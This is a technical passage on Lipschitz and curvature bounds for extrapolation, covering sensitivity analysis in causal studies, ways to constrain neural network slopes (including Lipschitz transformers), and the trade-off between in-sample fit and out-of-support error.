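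Suppose a doctor would prescribe 1.5 units only if the response is at least 8 points. The response at dose 1 is 10, so the lower limit at 1.5 units is $10 - 0.5K$, which is at least 8 only if $K \le 4$. But the study already contains slopes of 10, so $K$ must be at least 10. The doctor could instead limit only how fast the response can fall. If it falls by at most 4 points per unit beyond dose 1, it is still at least 8 at 1.5 units. A pharmacologist might be able to say whether the larger dose could be toxic enough to reverse the benefit faster than that.

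An analyst who varies the bound in this way learns which assumption her conclusion depends on, but not whether that assumption is true.

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, use the data to choose a reference value for $L$. They estimate the average effect of a treatment when some types of people almost always or almost never receive it. Analysts often drop such people, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. Ma and colleagues compute how large the bias could be for increasing values of $L$. To get the reference value, they calculate the slope of the fitted regression between each person and every other person in the region with enough data. They then take a chosen percentile of each person's slopes and use the largest of these percentiles.

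In a simulation with one characteristic, the 80th percentile gave $L \approx 5$ and the 95th gave $L \approx 14$. At $L = 5$, the interval for the effect among the dropped people was almost entirely above zero. At $L = 14$, it was much wider and reliably contained the true effect. The choice of $L$ matters a great deal because the interval's width depends on $L$, the noise level and the characteristics of the people in the study, but not on their outcomes.

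The team also used data from a randomised trial in Pennsylvania that offered bonuses to unemployed people who found work, where the true effect is known. They resampled 539 records so that some types of people rarely received the bonus or rarely went without it. As the overlap worsened, the usual estimate with dropped records missed the true effect. The Lipschitz interval contained the effect among the dropped people even at the 80th percentile. The 95th percentile was only 0.32, compared with 14 in the simulation. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the 60 characteristics in the trial data, so a value of $L$ from one problem cannot simply be carried over to another.

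Percentiles are a pragmatic choice, since the steepest slopes may be due to noise. But they can't exceed the steepest slope in the data. For exact readings of $x^2$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope between two points is the sum of their inputs, so no slope exceeds 2, and the 95th percentile rule gives 1.95. Every percentile is therefore too low for the interval from 1 to 1.5, where the average slope is 2.5.

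Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, apply a similar analysis to policies that change everybody's exposure by a rule, such as cutting each person's pesticide exposure by 20%. In their data, exposure to five of the seven classes of pesticide had a correlation above 0.8 with exposure to another class, so even a modest change in some of them produces combinations that hardly anyone had. For each such combination, they use the nearest well-supported one and allow the average outcome to differ by up to $L$ times the distance between the two. The full envelope would be narrower, but this interval is easier to interpret and, with a small modification, allows standard confidence intervals.

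A reanalysis examined data on pesticides and high blood pressure in pregnant women. Methods that assume adequate data everywhere had suggested protective associations, but these no longer held when the outcome was allowed to vary modestly outside the well-supported region. This negative result is useful because readers can see that the original finding depended on extrapolation without accepting any particular $L$.

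### Knowledge from outside the study

Koo and colleagues also point out that their interval needs the Lipschitz inequality to hold only between each unsupported combination and the supported one they compare it with. This makes the bound easier to discuss with an expert, because a pharmacologist, for example, can more easily say how much the response to a drug could change between two doses than name the steepest slope at any single dose. Suppose the response jumps by 2 points between doses of 1.20 and 1.21 units and is flat otherwise. The gradient within that jump is 200, but between 1 and 1.5 units the response changes by only 2 points, an average of 4 per unit.

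*Smooth Sailing* (2025) uses background knowledge to choose a bound. It estimates associations between variables measured at different places, and in an experiment on tree cover in the United States it sets $L$ to 0.2 percentage points of tree cover per kilometre, so that a change of one point takes at least 5 kilometres. A tenth of that value would be enough in the Midwest, where tree cover is fairly uniform, but tree cover changes much faster in the mountains of the West. The paper recommends choosing a reasonable constant from such knowledge and then increasing it to be safe. In tests with values of $L$ from 0.001 to 1, the coverage of the confidence intervals supported erring on the high side.

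This works well for tree cover because people have seen many other landscapes. The clinic would need similar evidence, such as trials of related drugs at high doses. Background knowledge is the only check described here that gives information about the region without data, so only it can support a bound there. But the bound may still fail if the new region differs from the familiar ones, as when a drug has a toxic effect that related drugs lack.

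### Hiding the outermost data

An analyst can also try the extrapolation on existing data by withholding the responses at the highest doses, calculating the limits from the rest, and checking whether the withheld responses fall within those limits.

For $x^2$ observed from 0 to 1, suppose she hides the doses above 0.8. The highest remaining slope is 1.6, so the first-order limits at dose 1 are 0.64 and $0.64 + 1.6 \times 0.2 = 0.96$. The true value is 1, so the test correctly rejects the assumption. But the miss is only 0.04, compared with 0.25 at dose 1.5. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, she would need more than 600 readings at dose 1 for the miss to be twice the standard error. It may be easier to look for a trend in the slopes. The highest slopes in the four quarters of the range are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which strongly suggests that the slope will keep rising beyond 2.

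The sine passes the test, even though the limits fail as soon as she extrapolates past π. If she observes it from 0 to π and hides everything above 0.8π, the remaining data still include second derivatives from −1 to 0. The second-order limits at π are −0.12 and 0.08, which contain the true value of 0. The other hidden values also fall inside their limits, because the sine curves downwards all the way to π.

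Failing the test is therefore good evidence against an assumption, but passing it shows only that the assumption would have worked for a shorter extrapolation inside the known range. A drug that becomes toxic at 1.2 units would pass every such test in a study that stops at 1 unit.

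## How can a neural network be held to a derivative bound?

An analyst can prove a derivative bound for her own neural network because she knows its formula, although no data can confirm such a bound for the true function outside the support. The network is a chain of layers, so bounding the derivative of each layer bounds the derivative of the whole network. This bound holds at every input, including those far from the data.

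### Multiplying the layers' constants

A standard layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a fixed vector, and applies an *activation function* to each coordinate. The matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its *spectral norm* $\|W\|$, which is its largest singular value. The most common activation function, ReLU, is $\max(0, x)$. Its slope is 0 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If a layer $g$ follows a layer $h$, then

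$$\|g(h(x)) - g(h(y))\| \le L_g\,\|h(x) - h(y)\| \le L_g L_h\,\|x - y\|,$$

so the constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants.

For ten layers of norm 1.5, the product of the norms is $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, but the network's true Lipschitz constant can be much smaller. Suppose each layer has two coordinates. The odd layers multiply the first by 1.5 and the second by 2/3, and the even layers do the reverse. Each layer still has norm 1.5, but the ten together return any positive input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If we replace 2/3 with 0, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. The constant reaches 57.7 only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

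Activation functions and residual connections also contribute factors to the product. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the constant of GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, as about 1.13, so using it in ten layers multiplies the bound by about 3.4. They also correct the constants that earlier papers used for the sigmoid and softmax functions, from 1 to 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its input, has a constant of up to 1 plus the layer's constant, so ten blocks whose layers each have constant 1 can have a bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

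Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, so most methods compute a tighter upper bound or an estimate. Luo and colleagues describe a method that measures how well the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. If these directions were random and independent, and one direction dominated each wide layer, the product for $n$ layers would shrink by a factor of about $\pi^{n-1}$. For our ten layers, that would lower the product from 57.7 to about 0.002. Training makes the layers depend on each other, so this figure is not a guaranteed bound, but it shows how far below the product the exact constant can be.

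An analyst can also bound the slope over a limited region. For extrapolation, a convex region containing both the study doses and the new doses is enough. The Fast-Lip method calculates the range of each ReLU unit's input over such a region. Units that are always on or always off in that region behave linearly, so only the others need a worst-case calculation.

### Spectral normalisation

*Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training. The guarantee covers every possible input, provided the norm is correct. Programs usually estimate it by power iteration, which starts with a random unit vector $u$ and repeats two steps:

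$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}.$$

The estimate, $u^\top W v$, can never exceed the true norm, because the norm is the largest value that any pair of unit vectors gives. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) warns that stopping the iteration early therefore makes a network look flatter than it is.

For example, if a matrix has singular values 1.5 and 1.4, and the starting vector has equal parts in the two corresponding directions, one round gives an estimate of 1.454. Dividing the matrix by this estimate leaves it with a norm of 1.03, so ten such layers could have a constant of 1.36 when the analyst believes it is 1. She can avoid the error by computing the exact norms once, after training, or by using Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

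Such errors have caused false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the code for GloRo, a method for training classifiers that resist small changes to their inputs. The check uncovered flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

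Dividing the matrix also shrinks singular values that were already small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) propose reducing mainly the large ones. If $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then $WW^\top W = U\Sigma^3V^\top$, so an odd polynomial in $W$ applies the same polynomial to each singular value. Their "soft cap" first applies $x - ax^3$ and then $x + ax^3$. With $a = 0.1$, it lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but changes a value of 0.1 by less than $10^{-6}$.

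This works best with an optimiser called Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate α. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction γα at each step, then also gives a strict bound. If the norm is at most $1/\gamma$ before a step, afterwards it is at most

$$(1 - \gamma\alpha)\,\frac{1}{\gamma} + \alpha = \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The popular optimiser AdamW has no such limit on its updates, so weight decay guarantees nothing there.

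### Layers built to have constant 1

Instead of correcting the weights after each step, an analyst can build layers that have constant 1 for every setting of their parameters. The usual choice is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. One construction takes any square matrix θ and uses $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions,

$$\theta - \theta^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -a \\ a & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

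for some number $a$, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $a$. Gradient descent can change $a$ freely without ever breaking the constraint. After training, the analyst computes the rotation matrix once and stores it, so predictions cost no more than usual.

A weaker version adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the training loss. The penalty pushes $W$ towards orthogonality but competes with the fit to the data, so the final constant may exceed 1. A third option keeps the matrices orthogonal by restricting each training step to the set of orthogonal matrices.

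For a regression with bound $K$, the analyst trains a network with constant 1 and multiplies its output by $K$. In the clinic, with $K = 10$, the result never changes by more than 10 points per unit of dose, anywhere. (If she rescales the doses before training, she has to include that factor too.)

ReLU works badly with this approach. No plain stack of ReLU layers with norm at most 1 can represent $|x|$, whose slope is 1 in absolute value except at zero. For example, a first layer of norm 1 can map $x$ to the pair $(x/\sqrt2, -x/\sqrt2)$. After ReLU, at most one of the two is nonzero, and an output layer with weights $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives $|x|/2$, which has half the required slope.

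If the activation instead sorts the pair in descending order, the result is $(|x|/\sqrt2, -|x|/\sqrt2)$, and output weights of $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ give $|x|$. Sorting only rearranges coordinates, so it doesn't shorten vectors. Brau and colleagues report proofs that sorting networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1, when distances are measured by the largest coordinate. ReLU networks with suitable residual blocks can do the same on a closed and bounded region. Both results cover functions with a single numerical output, as in regression. So the constraint need not exclude the true function, as long as $K$ is large enough for it.

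### Gradient penalties

A *gradient penalty* is easier to add to an existing program. At each training input, the program computes the gradient of the network and adds a cost when its length exceeds $K$, for example

$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\, \|\nabla \hat f(x_i)\| - K\big)^2,$$

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length over the whole domain, but this sum contains only the training inputs. A penalty of zero therefore certifies nothing anywhere else.

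In the clinic example, let $K = 10$ and consider the function $10x + 190\max(0, x - 1)$, which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. It fits every record below dose 1 and its slope there is 10, so the penalty is zero. Beyond dose 1 the slope is 200, and the prediction at 1.5 units is 110 points. If the drug's effect levels off at 11 points, the prediction is 99 points too high.

The penalty needs no responses, so the analyst can also apply it at doses that nobody has received. This makes steep stretches outside the study less likely, and she should include any doses she knows doctors will prescribe. The penalty still checks only the points she chooses. Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER, which estimates the largest gradient length around an input by sampling gradient lengths there and fitting an extreme-value distribution to their maxima. This estimate can be too low.

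### Learning rates and optimal control

Two papers from 2025 try to limit the slope through the training procedure. Sung, Kratsios and Forman (2025), in *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints*, use the fact that weights which start small and move little must remain small. At step $s$, they cap the learning rate so that neither weight matrix can move by more than $2Cg(s)/N$, where $N$ is the number of records, $C$ is a constant and $g$ is a chosen schedule that eventually decays. If $G$ limits the sum of $g$ over all the steps, the trained network's constant is, with high probability, at most

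$$L_\sigma\left(r_0 + \frac{2CG}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $L_\sigma$ is the constant of the activation function and $r_0$ limits the norms of the two random starting matrices. The square arises because the network has two layers.

This bound holds at every input because it concerns the weights. But $r_0$ is larger than $\sqrt p$ for a network with $p$ hidden units, so for $p = 200$ and $L_\sigma = 1$ the bound exceeds 200 before training begins. With $C$ and $G$ fixed, a large sample also forces the weights to stay close to their random starting values. The theorem covers only two-layer networks.

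The paper's experiments use a single input and leave unclear how much learning-rate decay helps. The abstract reports that networks with a constant learning rate were similarly regular, but the experimental section reports significantly smaller constants with decay.

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, treat a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a system that moves its internal state over a time $T$. They add a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared speed, summed over the path, to the training loss. Let $B$ be the norm of the output layer. If $\lambda > TB^2$ and the loss is convex, their Theorem 2 bounds the difference between two outputs $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$ of the optimally trained model:

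$$\|\tilde y_1 - \tilde y_2\| \le \frac{1}{1 - TB^2/\lambda}\left(B\,\|x_1 - x_2\| + \frac{TB^2}{\lambda}\,\|y_1 - y_2\|\right),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs after the model's first processing step, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the target responses. For a fixed target, the constant is $B/(1 - TB^2/\lambda)$. With $B = T = 1$, this is 2 for λ = 2 and 1.11 for λ = 10.

The second term matters in regression because targets vary with the inputs. Suppose there is one input, with squared loss $\tfrac12(\tilde y - y)^2$, $B = T = 1$ and λ = 2. The path with the smallest penalty moves at a constant speed $v$, so training minimises $\tfrac12(x + v - y)^2 + v^2$. The solution is $v = (y - x)/3$, which gives an output of $(2x + y)/3$. If the data follow $y = 10x$, the model has slope 4, twice the constant for a fixed target. Steeper data would produce a steeper model, so λ, unlike $K$, does not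 set a limit in advance.

Theorem 2 also describes the best possible path, which a trained network may not find. The penalty, like a gradient penalty, is averaged over training examples, so it does not restrict paths that start outside the training support.

Kan and colleagues report better predictions in all seven of their experiments. On the MNIST digits, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 97.1%, but a version without the penalty reached 96.8%, so most of the gain came from the change in architecture. On web text, the test loss of a model with 124 million parameters fell from 3.21 to 3.03. These figures don't measure the slope of the trained networks, which could be well above or below what the theorem suggests.

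### Why attention has no global constant

The product of layer constants gives no finite bound for a standard transformer, because its *attention* layers have no finite constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on dot products between tokens, so the inputs determine both the weights and the values being averaged.

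A small example shows the problem. Let the tokens be single numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with all weight matrices equal to 1. The new value of the first token is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}}.$$

Set $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = s$ and $x_3 = -s$. All three weights are then 1/3 and the output is zero. If $x_1$ rises slightly, weight moves from $-s$ to $s$, and the output rises with slope $1/3 + 2s^2/3$. That slope is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

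The constant is finite on a bounded set of inputs, though often large. Luo and colleagues quote a bound that grows roughly with the square of the inputs' size and the square root of the number of tokens. The bound for a single layer is about 11,000 with 1,000 tokens, inputs of size up to 10 and weight norms of 1. Inputs farther from the data can also be larger, so the constant may grow with the distance δ, and the error bound on extrapolation then grows faster than proportionally to δ.

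Several replacements for the dot product make the constant finite or easier to control. One uses the negative squared distance between tokens, but its bound gets worse for longer sequences. LipsFormer, a transformer built from Lipschitz components, uses the cosine of the angle between tokens, so the lengths of the token vectors don't matter. This requires a small positive number in the denominator, because the slope of dividing a vector by its length grows without limit as the vector approaches zero. Newhouse and colleagues note that LipsFormer's official code sets this number to zero, which may make a bound impossible. Layer normalisation, another standard component, has the same problem when all the entries of a token are nearly equal.

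### The accuracy of Lipschitz transformers

Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but divide it by the dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. If the tokens have a root mean square of at most 1, this form of attention has constant 1. They also remove layer normalisation, divide GELU by its maximum slope, and cap the size of the tokens that enter the network. For $N$ residual blocks, they replace $x + \text{block}(x)$ with

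$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

which has constant 1 whenever the block does. They then limit the norm of every weight matrix throughout training and combine the resulting constants into a bound for the whole network. The bound measures an input by the largest root mean square of any of its tokens.

They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly. The matrix norms are scaled to account for each matrix's size.

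| Limit on each matrix norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8, with soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None, standard architecture | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A bound of 10 lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The team recovered that accuracy only by training on four times as many tokens and letting the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which is too large to usefully limit extrapolation error.

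The real slope is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so its layers were far from their worst case. But measurements on one batch cannot prove a bound on the slope, and nobody has yet tried the tighter calculations for ordinary networks on these models.

Constraining the bound reduced performance much less on easier tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. A plain network that classifies small colour images matched a standard model's accuracy of 45% with a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the standard model. Many networks therefore have a larger calculated bound than their task requires, and a constraint can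 remove much of the excess with little loss of performance. The results for internet text suggest that this becomes harder with scale, but they come from one architecture and one way of calculating the bound.

### Bounding the second derivative

The second-order error limit, $M\delta^2$ for two functions that agree on the support, requires a bound on the curvature of the network as well as of the true function. A smooth activation function makes this possible. If a layer has Lipschitz constant $L_h$ and second-derivative bound $M_h$, and the network before it has constants $L$ and $M$, the chain rule gives

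$$M_{\text{new}} \le M_h L^2 + L_h M.$$

The first term is the layer's curvature multiplied by the square of the slope of all the layers before it. The second is the curvature of those earlier layers multiplied by this layer's slope.

The activation function tanh has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most 0.77, so a tanh layer with weight norm $w$ has $L_h \le w$ and $M_h \le 0.77w^2$. The bound on the second derivative is 7.7 for ten layers of norm 1 and about 7,500 for ten layers of norm 1.5. The curvature bound grows much faster with depth than the slope bound, so keeping it small enough to be useful requires tight control of the layer norms.

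We can't set $M = 0$ for a ReLU network, even though it consists of linear pieces and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The function $200\max(0, x - 1)$ equals zero throughout the clinic's study and has a second derivative of zero at every dose except 1. If the second-order argument applied with $M = 0$, the function would have to stay at zero, but it equals 100 at 1.5 units.

The Taylor argument holds only if the slope changes gradually, at a rate given by the second derivative. At a kink, the slope jumps, however small the second derivative is on either side. The first-order bound still holds, because a function with kinks can't rise faster than its steepest piece. Sorting layers also have kinks, so they don't give a second-order bound either.

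Smoothing ReLU's kink makes the hidden curvature show up in the second derivative. The function $\log(1 + e^{\beta x})/\beta$ approaches ReLU as β grows, and its second derivative reaches $\beta/4$ at zero. With β = 100 and an output weight of 200, the second derivative there is 5,000. The analyst can get a small $M$ only by choosing a function that bends slowly.

A curvature bound can also extend a slope check at separate points to all the points between them. Suppose a network's only input is a dose, its second derivative is at most 7.7, and the analyst finds slopes of at most $K$ at doses spaced 0.01 apart. Every dose in between is within 0.005 of a checked one, so the slope there never exceeds $K + 0.04$. With ten inputs, a grid of 100 values per input would have $10^{20}$ points, so the method is practical only for networks with a few inputs.

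### The model's share of the error

All these methods lower only the model's constant, $L_{\hat f}$, in the error limit $(L_f + L_{\hat f})\delta$. Suppose the analyst in the clinic replaces a network whose only known bound is 57.7 with one whose bound is 10. At 1.5 units, the model's share of the limit falls from about 29 points to 5, while the share from $L_f$ stays the same.

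## What does a tighter or looser bound cost?

Lowering the limit on a model's slope reduces the error it can make outside the training data. But if the limit is too low, the model can't follow the true function within the training data. The best limit therefore depends on how far the test inputs are from the training data.

### The sine example

Suppose the true function is $\sin(5x)$, whose slope never exceeds 5, and the support is the interval from 0 to 1. The analyst knows $f$ on the support and chooses a model with Lipschitz constant at most $K$. If $K$ is below 5, the model can't keep up with the steepest stretches of the curve. Its largest error on the support is then at least

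$$E(K) = \tfrac12 \sup_{x,y}\big\{|f(x)-f(y)| - K|x-y|\big\},$$

and some model achieves exactly this.

To show that no model does better, suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant at most $K$ and error at most $η$ on the support. For any two points $x$ and $y$ in the support, the triangle inequality gives $|f(x)-f(y)| \le |f(x)-g(x)| + |g(x)-g(y)| + |g(y)-f(y)| \le 2η + K|x-y|$. So $η$ is at least half of $|f(x)-f(y)| - K|x-y|$ for every such pair.

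For a model that achieves it, take

$$g(x) = \inf_y\,\{f(y) + K|x-y|\} + E(K).$$

Apart from the added constant, $g$ has the same form as the upper limit of the extrapolation envelope, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $K$. Setting $y = x$ gives $g(x) \le f(x) + E(K)$. By the definition of $E(K)$, we also have $f(y) + K|x-y| \ge f(x) - 2E(K)$ for every $y$, so $g(x) \ge f(x) - E(K)$.

For the sine, the worst pair of points lies at equal distances $t$ on either side of 0.63, where the curve crosses zero. The curve drops by $2\sin(5t)$ between them and the model can drop by at most $2Kt$, so $E(K)$ is the largest value of $\sin(5t) - Kt$. This maximum is 0.244 for $K = 3$ (at $t = 0.185$) and 0.085 for $K = 4$.

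The error limit for a model with an imperfect fit was $(L_f + L_{\hat f})\delta + \eta$, which here becomes $(5+K)\delta + E(K)$.

| K | Misfit on the support | Limit at δ = 0.1 | Limit at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| 2.7 | 0.301 | 1.07 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 1.04 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| 4.4 | 0.039 | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
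| 8 | 0 | 1.30 | 2.60 |

Both columns are U-shaped. Raising $K$ slightly lowers the misfit by $t$ times the increase, but adds δ times the increase to the error outside. At $K = 3$, where $t = 0.185$, a looser limit helps if δ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2. The two effects balance when $t = \delta$, which gives $K = 5\cos(5\delta)$, or about 4.4 for δ = 0.1 and 2.7 for δ = 0.2. Once δ reaches 0.31, the best model is a constant.

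The U-shaped curve is nearly flat around its minimum. At δ = 0.1, any $K$ from 3.5 to 5 gives a limit within 3% of the lowest, whereas $K = 50$ gives a limit of 5.5. An analyst who is unsure of the best $K$ therefore loses little by missing it slightly, but a great deal by choosing a $K$ so large that it barely restricts the slope.

These limits are conservative because they are derived by assuming that the largest misfit occurs at the edge of the support. They also use no information about $f$ except its slope. The sine stays between −1 and 1, so a model that always predicts zero is never wrong by more than 1. An analyst who knew that range would prefer this error bound of 1 to any limit in the last column.

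### A flat model does not make the truth flat

The 5 in $(5+K)\delta$ comes from the true function, so restricting the model doesn't change it. An analyst who fits a model with slope at most 3 gets a limit of 1.04 at δ = 0.1. If she also assumed that the true function has slope at most 3, she would calculate $6 \times 0.1 + 0.244 = 0.84$, but this would not be a guaranteed limit.

Suppose she has to predict the sine at 1.3. Its value at the edge of the support is −0.96, so if its slope were at most 3, it could rise no higher than −0.06. Its actual value at 1.3 is 0.22. With the correct bound of 5, the upper limit is 0.54 and the envelope contains the true value.

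### One constant or many

The sine example has a trade-off only because a single constant limits the model's slope everywhere. The analyst could instead match $f$ exactly on the support and keep the last value beyond it, as the midpoint rule does. Her error limit would then be $5\delta$, or 0.5 at δ = 0.1. With a single constant for the whole domain, the lowest error limit is $5\delta + \sin(5\delta)$, or 0.98, which is nearly twice as large.

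More generally, only the slopes on the way from the support to the test input matter. Let $k_f(s)$ and $k_{\hat f}(s)$ bound the gradients of the two functions at distance $s$ along the line from the nearest support point $z$ to $x$. Then

$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le |f(z)-\hat f(z)| + \int_0^{\|x-z\|} \big(k_f(s) + k_{\hat f}(s)\big)\,ds.$$

In the clinic, suppose the fitted model has a slope of 200 between doses of 0.20 and 0.21, perhaps because of one odd record, and a slope of at most 2 beyond dose 1. With $L_f = 10$ and a perfect fit at dose 1, the global constant again gives a limit of 105 points at 1.5 units, while the local slopes give a limit of $12 \times 0.5 = 6$ points.

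The analyst still has to assume $k_f$, and flattening the model outside the support requires knowing where the support ends. This boundary is easy to find when the only input is a dose, but very hard to find when the inputs are photographs, and there the same weights determine the network's slope on both sides of it. This is the main reason to accept the drawbacks of a global limit.

### The trade-off in general bounds

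A theorem by Liu and colleagues contains the same tension. For networks with Lipschitz constant at most $K$ and test distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ, their limit on the excess worst-case risk includes the terms

$$K^{-\alpha/(d+1)} + \rho K,$$

apart from constants, where α is the smoothness of the target and $d$ is the number of inputs. The network's inability to represent the target causes the first term, and its sensitivity to shifts causes the second. With one input and α = 1, a radius eight times larger lowers the best $K$ for these two terms by a factor of four.

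With more inputs, $K$ must increase by a much larger factor to achieve the same reduction in the first term. When α = 1, halving that term requires multiplying $K$ by 4 with one input and by 2,048 with ten. These figures come from an upper bound, so a particular function may need a much smaller increase.

The theorem also includes a term for estimation error, which grows with the network's width. Because the theorem requires a wider network when $K$ is larger, a small sample is a reason to choose a lower $K$ even if the distribution doesn't shift.

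Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, find the tension in classification. They train a classifier on synthetic inputs and apply it to real ones, assuming that the label probabilities at any given input are the same in both. They also assume that these probabilities have a Lipschitz constant $L_p$, and that each of the two labels has a probability above some κ > 0 everywhere. The model's output is the log-odds of one label, with Lipschitz constant at most $L_{\hat f}$ and absolute value at most $B$. With high probability, the error rate on real data then exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

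$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F} + r_n + \big(L_{\hat f} + (B+F)L_p\big)\,W_1}, \qquad F = \log\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ measures how poorly the best available model fits the label probabilities on synthetic data, and $r_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Lowering $L_{\hat f}$ raises $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, so Odunlami and colleagues note that the bound "might be U-shaped". They don't prove that it has a minimum at an intermediate value of $L_{\hat f}$.

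The bound can be useless even for a small problem. In one experiment, synthetic inputs fill a disc of radius 1 and real inputs fill the ring around it, out to radius 1.1. The true log-odds are four times the vertical coordinate, with probabilities clipped between 0.05 and 0.95. Then $L_p = 1$, $F = 2.94$ and $W_1 = 0.38$. With $B = F$, the truth alone contributes 2.26 to the bound. The proof converts this into an error-rate bound of $\sqrt{2 \times 2.26} \approx 2.1$, although no error rate can exceed 1.

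Odunlami and colleagues call the conversion very pessimistic and recommend another bound, which uses a ball around each synthetic input that the model classifies correctly. To find the radius, they divide the absolute values of the model's log-odds and the true log-odds at that input by their respective Lipschitz constants and take the smaller result. Neither function can reach zero inside the ball, so neither changes sign and the model makes the best possible decision throughout it. The excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input falls outside every ball.

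If the model matches the true log-odds in the disc example, the balls cover all but about 1% of the ring. The Wasserstein bound depends on how far every point must move out of the disc, whereas the ball-based bound needs only one confident point near each real input. But the balls' radii depend on the true log-odds, which the analyst doesn't know, so the bound can't certify a particular classifier, though it does explain why transfer can succeed.

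Dividing all of a classifier's log-odds by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times smaller but leaves every decision and every ball unchanged, whereas dividing a regression model's outputs by ten changes its predictions. A low constant therefore means little for a classifier's accuracy unless we compare it with the size of the log-odds.

Without any Lipschitz limit, a classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and nearly always wrong on real data. Odunlami and colleagues used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, 32,200 images in all. They deliberately built such a classifier by training a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and mislabelled real ones. Its error was 99.25% on real images and at most 0.5% on synthetic ones.

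Ordinary training produced no such failure. The team trained 90 networks of varied design on synthetic images only, and for each generator, error on synthetic images rose and fell with error on real ones, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92. Since ordinary training already seems to avoid the failure that a Lipschitz limit rules out, the limit's practical benefit must lie elsewhere.

### Bounds with many inputs

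*Into the danger zone* uses two cubes to show how the number of input variables, $d$, affects Wasserstein bounds. The training inputs are uniform in a cube with side 1, and the test inputs are uniform in a cube with side $1 + a$ that shares a corner with it. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions grows like $a\sqrt d$, and $W_2$ is exactly $a\sqrt{d/3}$ because the optimal transport plan stretches every coordinate by $1 + a$. The farthest corner of the larger cube is $a\sqrt d$ from the smaller one, so the pointwise limit grows at the same rate. The table uses $a = 0.1$ and $K = 1$ for both functions.

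| Inputs | $W_2$ | Distance to the support δ | Pointwise limit 2Kδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |

If the response is known to lie between 0 and 1, the limits for 100 and 10,000 inputs are vacuous.

This comparison keeps $K$ fixed as inputs are added, which isn't always right. The average of $d$ inputs has a gradient of length $1/\sqrt d$, so $K = 1/\sqrt d$ and the pointwise limit is 0.2 for any number of inputs. The growth makes the limit much too loose when the response depends on only a few inputs. If $f(x) = x_1$, the first input forces $K = 1$, while all the inputs contribute to δ. With 10,000 inputs the limit is 20, even though $f$ changes by at most 0.1 between the two cubes.

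Finite samples loosen the bound further, because a new input may be far from every record even inside the support. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has a volume of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. If a million records are spread uniformly over the unit cube, the chance that any of them lies within 2 of a given new input is below one in 3,000. A bound of $2L$ times the distance to the nearest record is then almost certainly above 4 for $L = 1$, even without any shift. Real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which makes the distances shorter.

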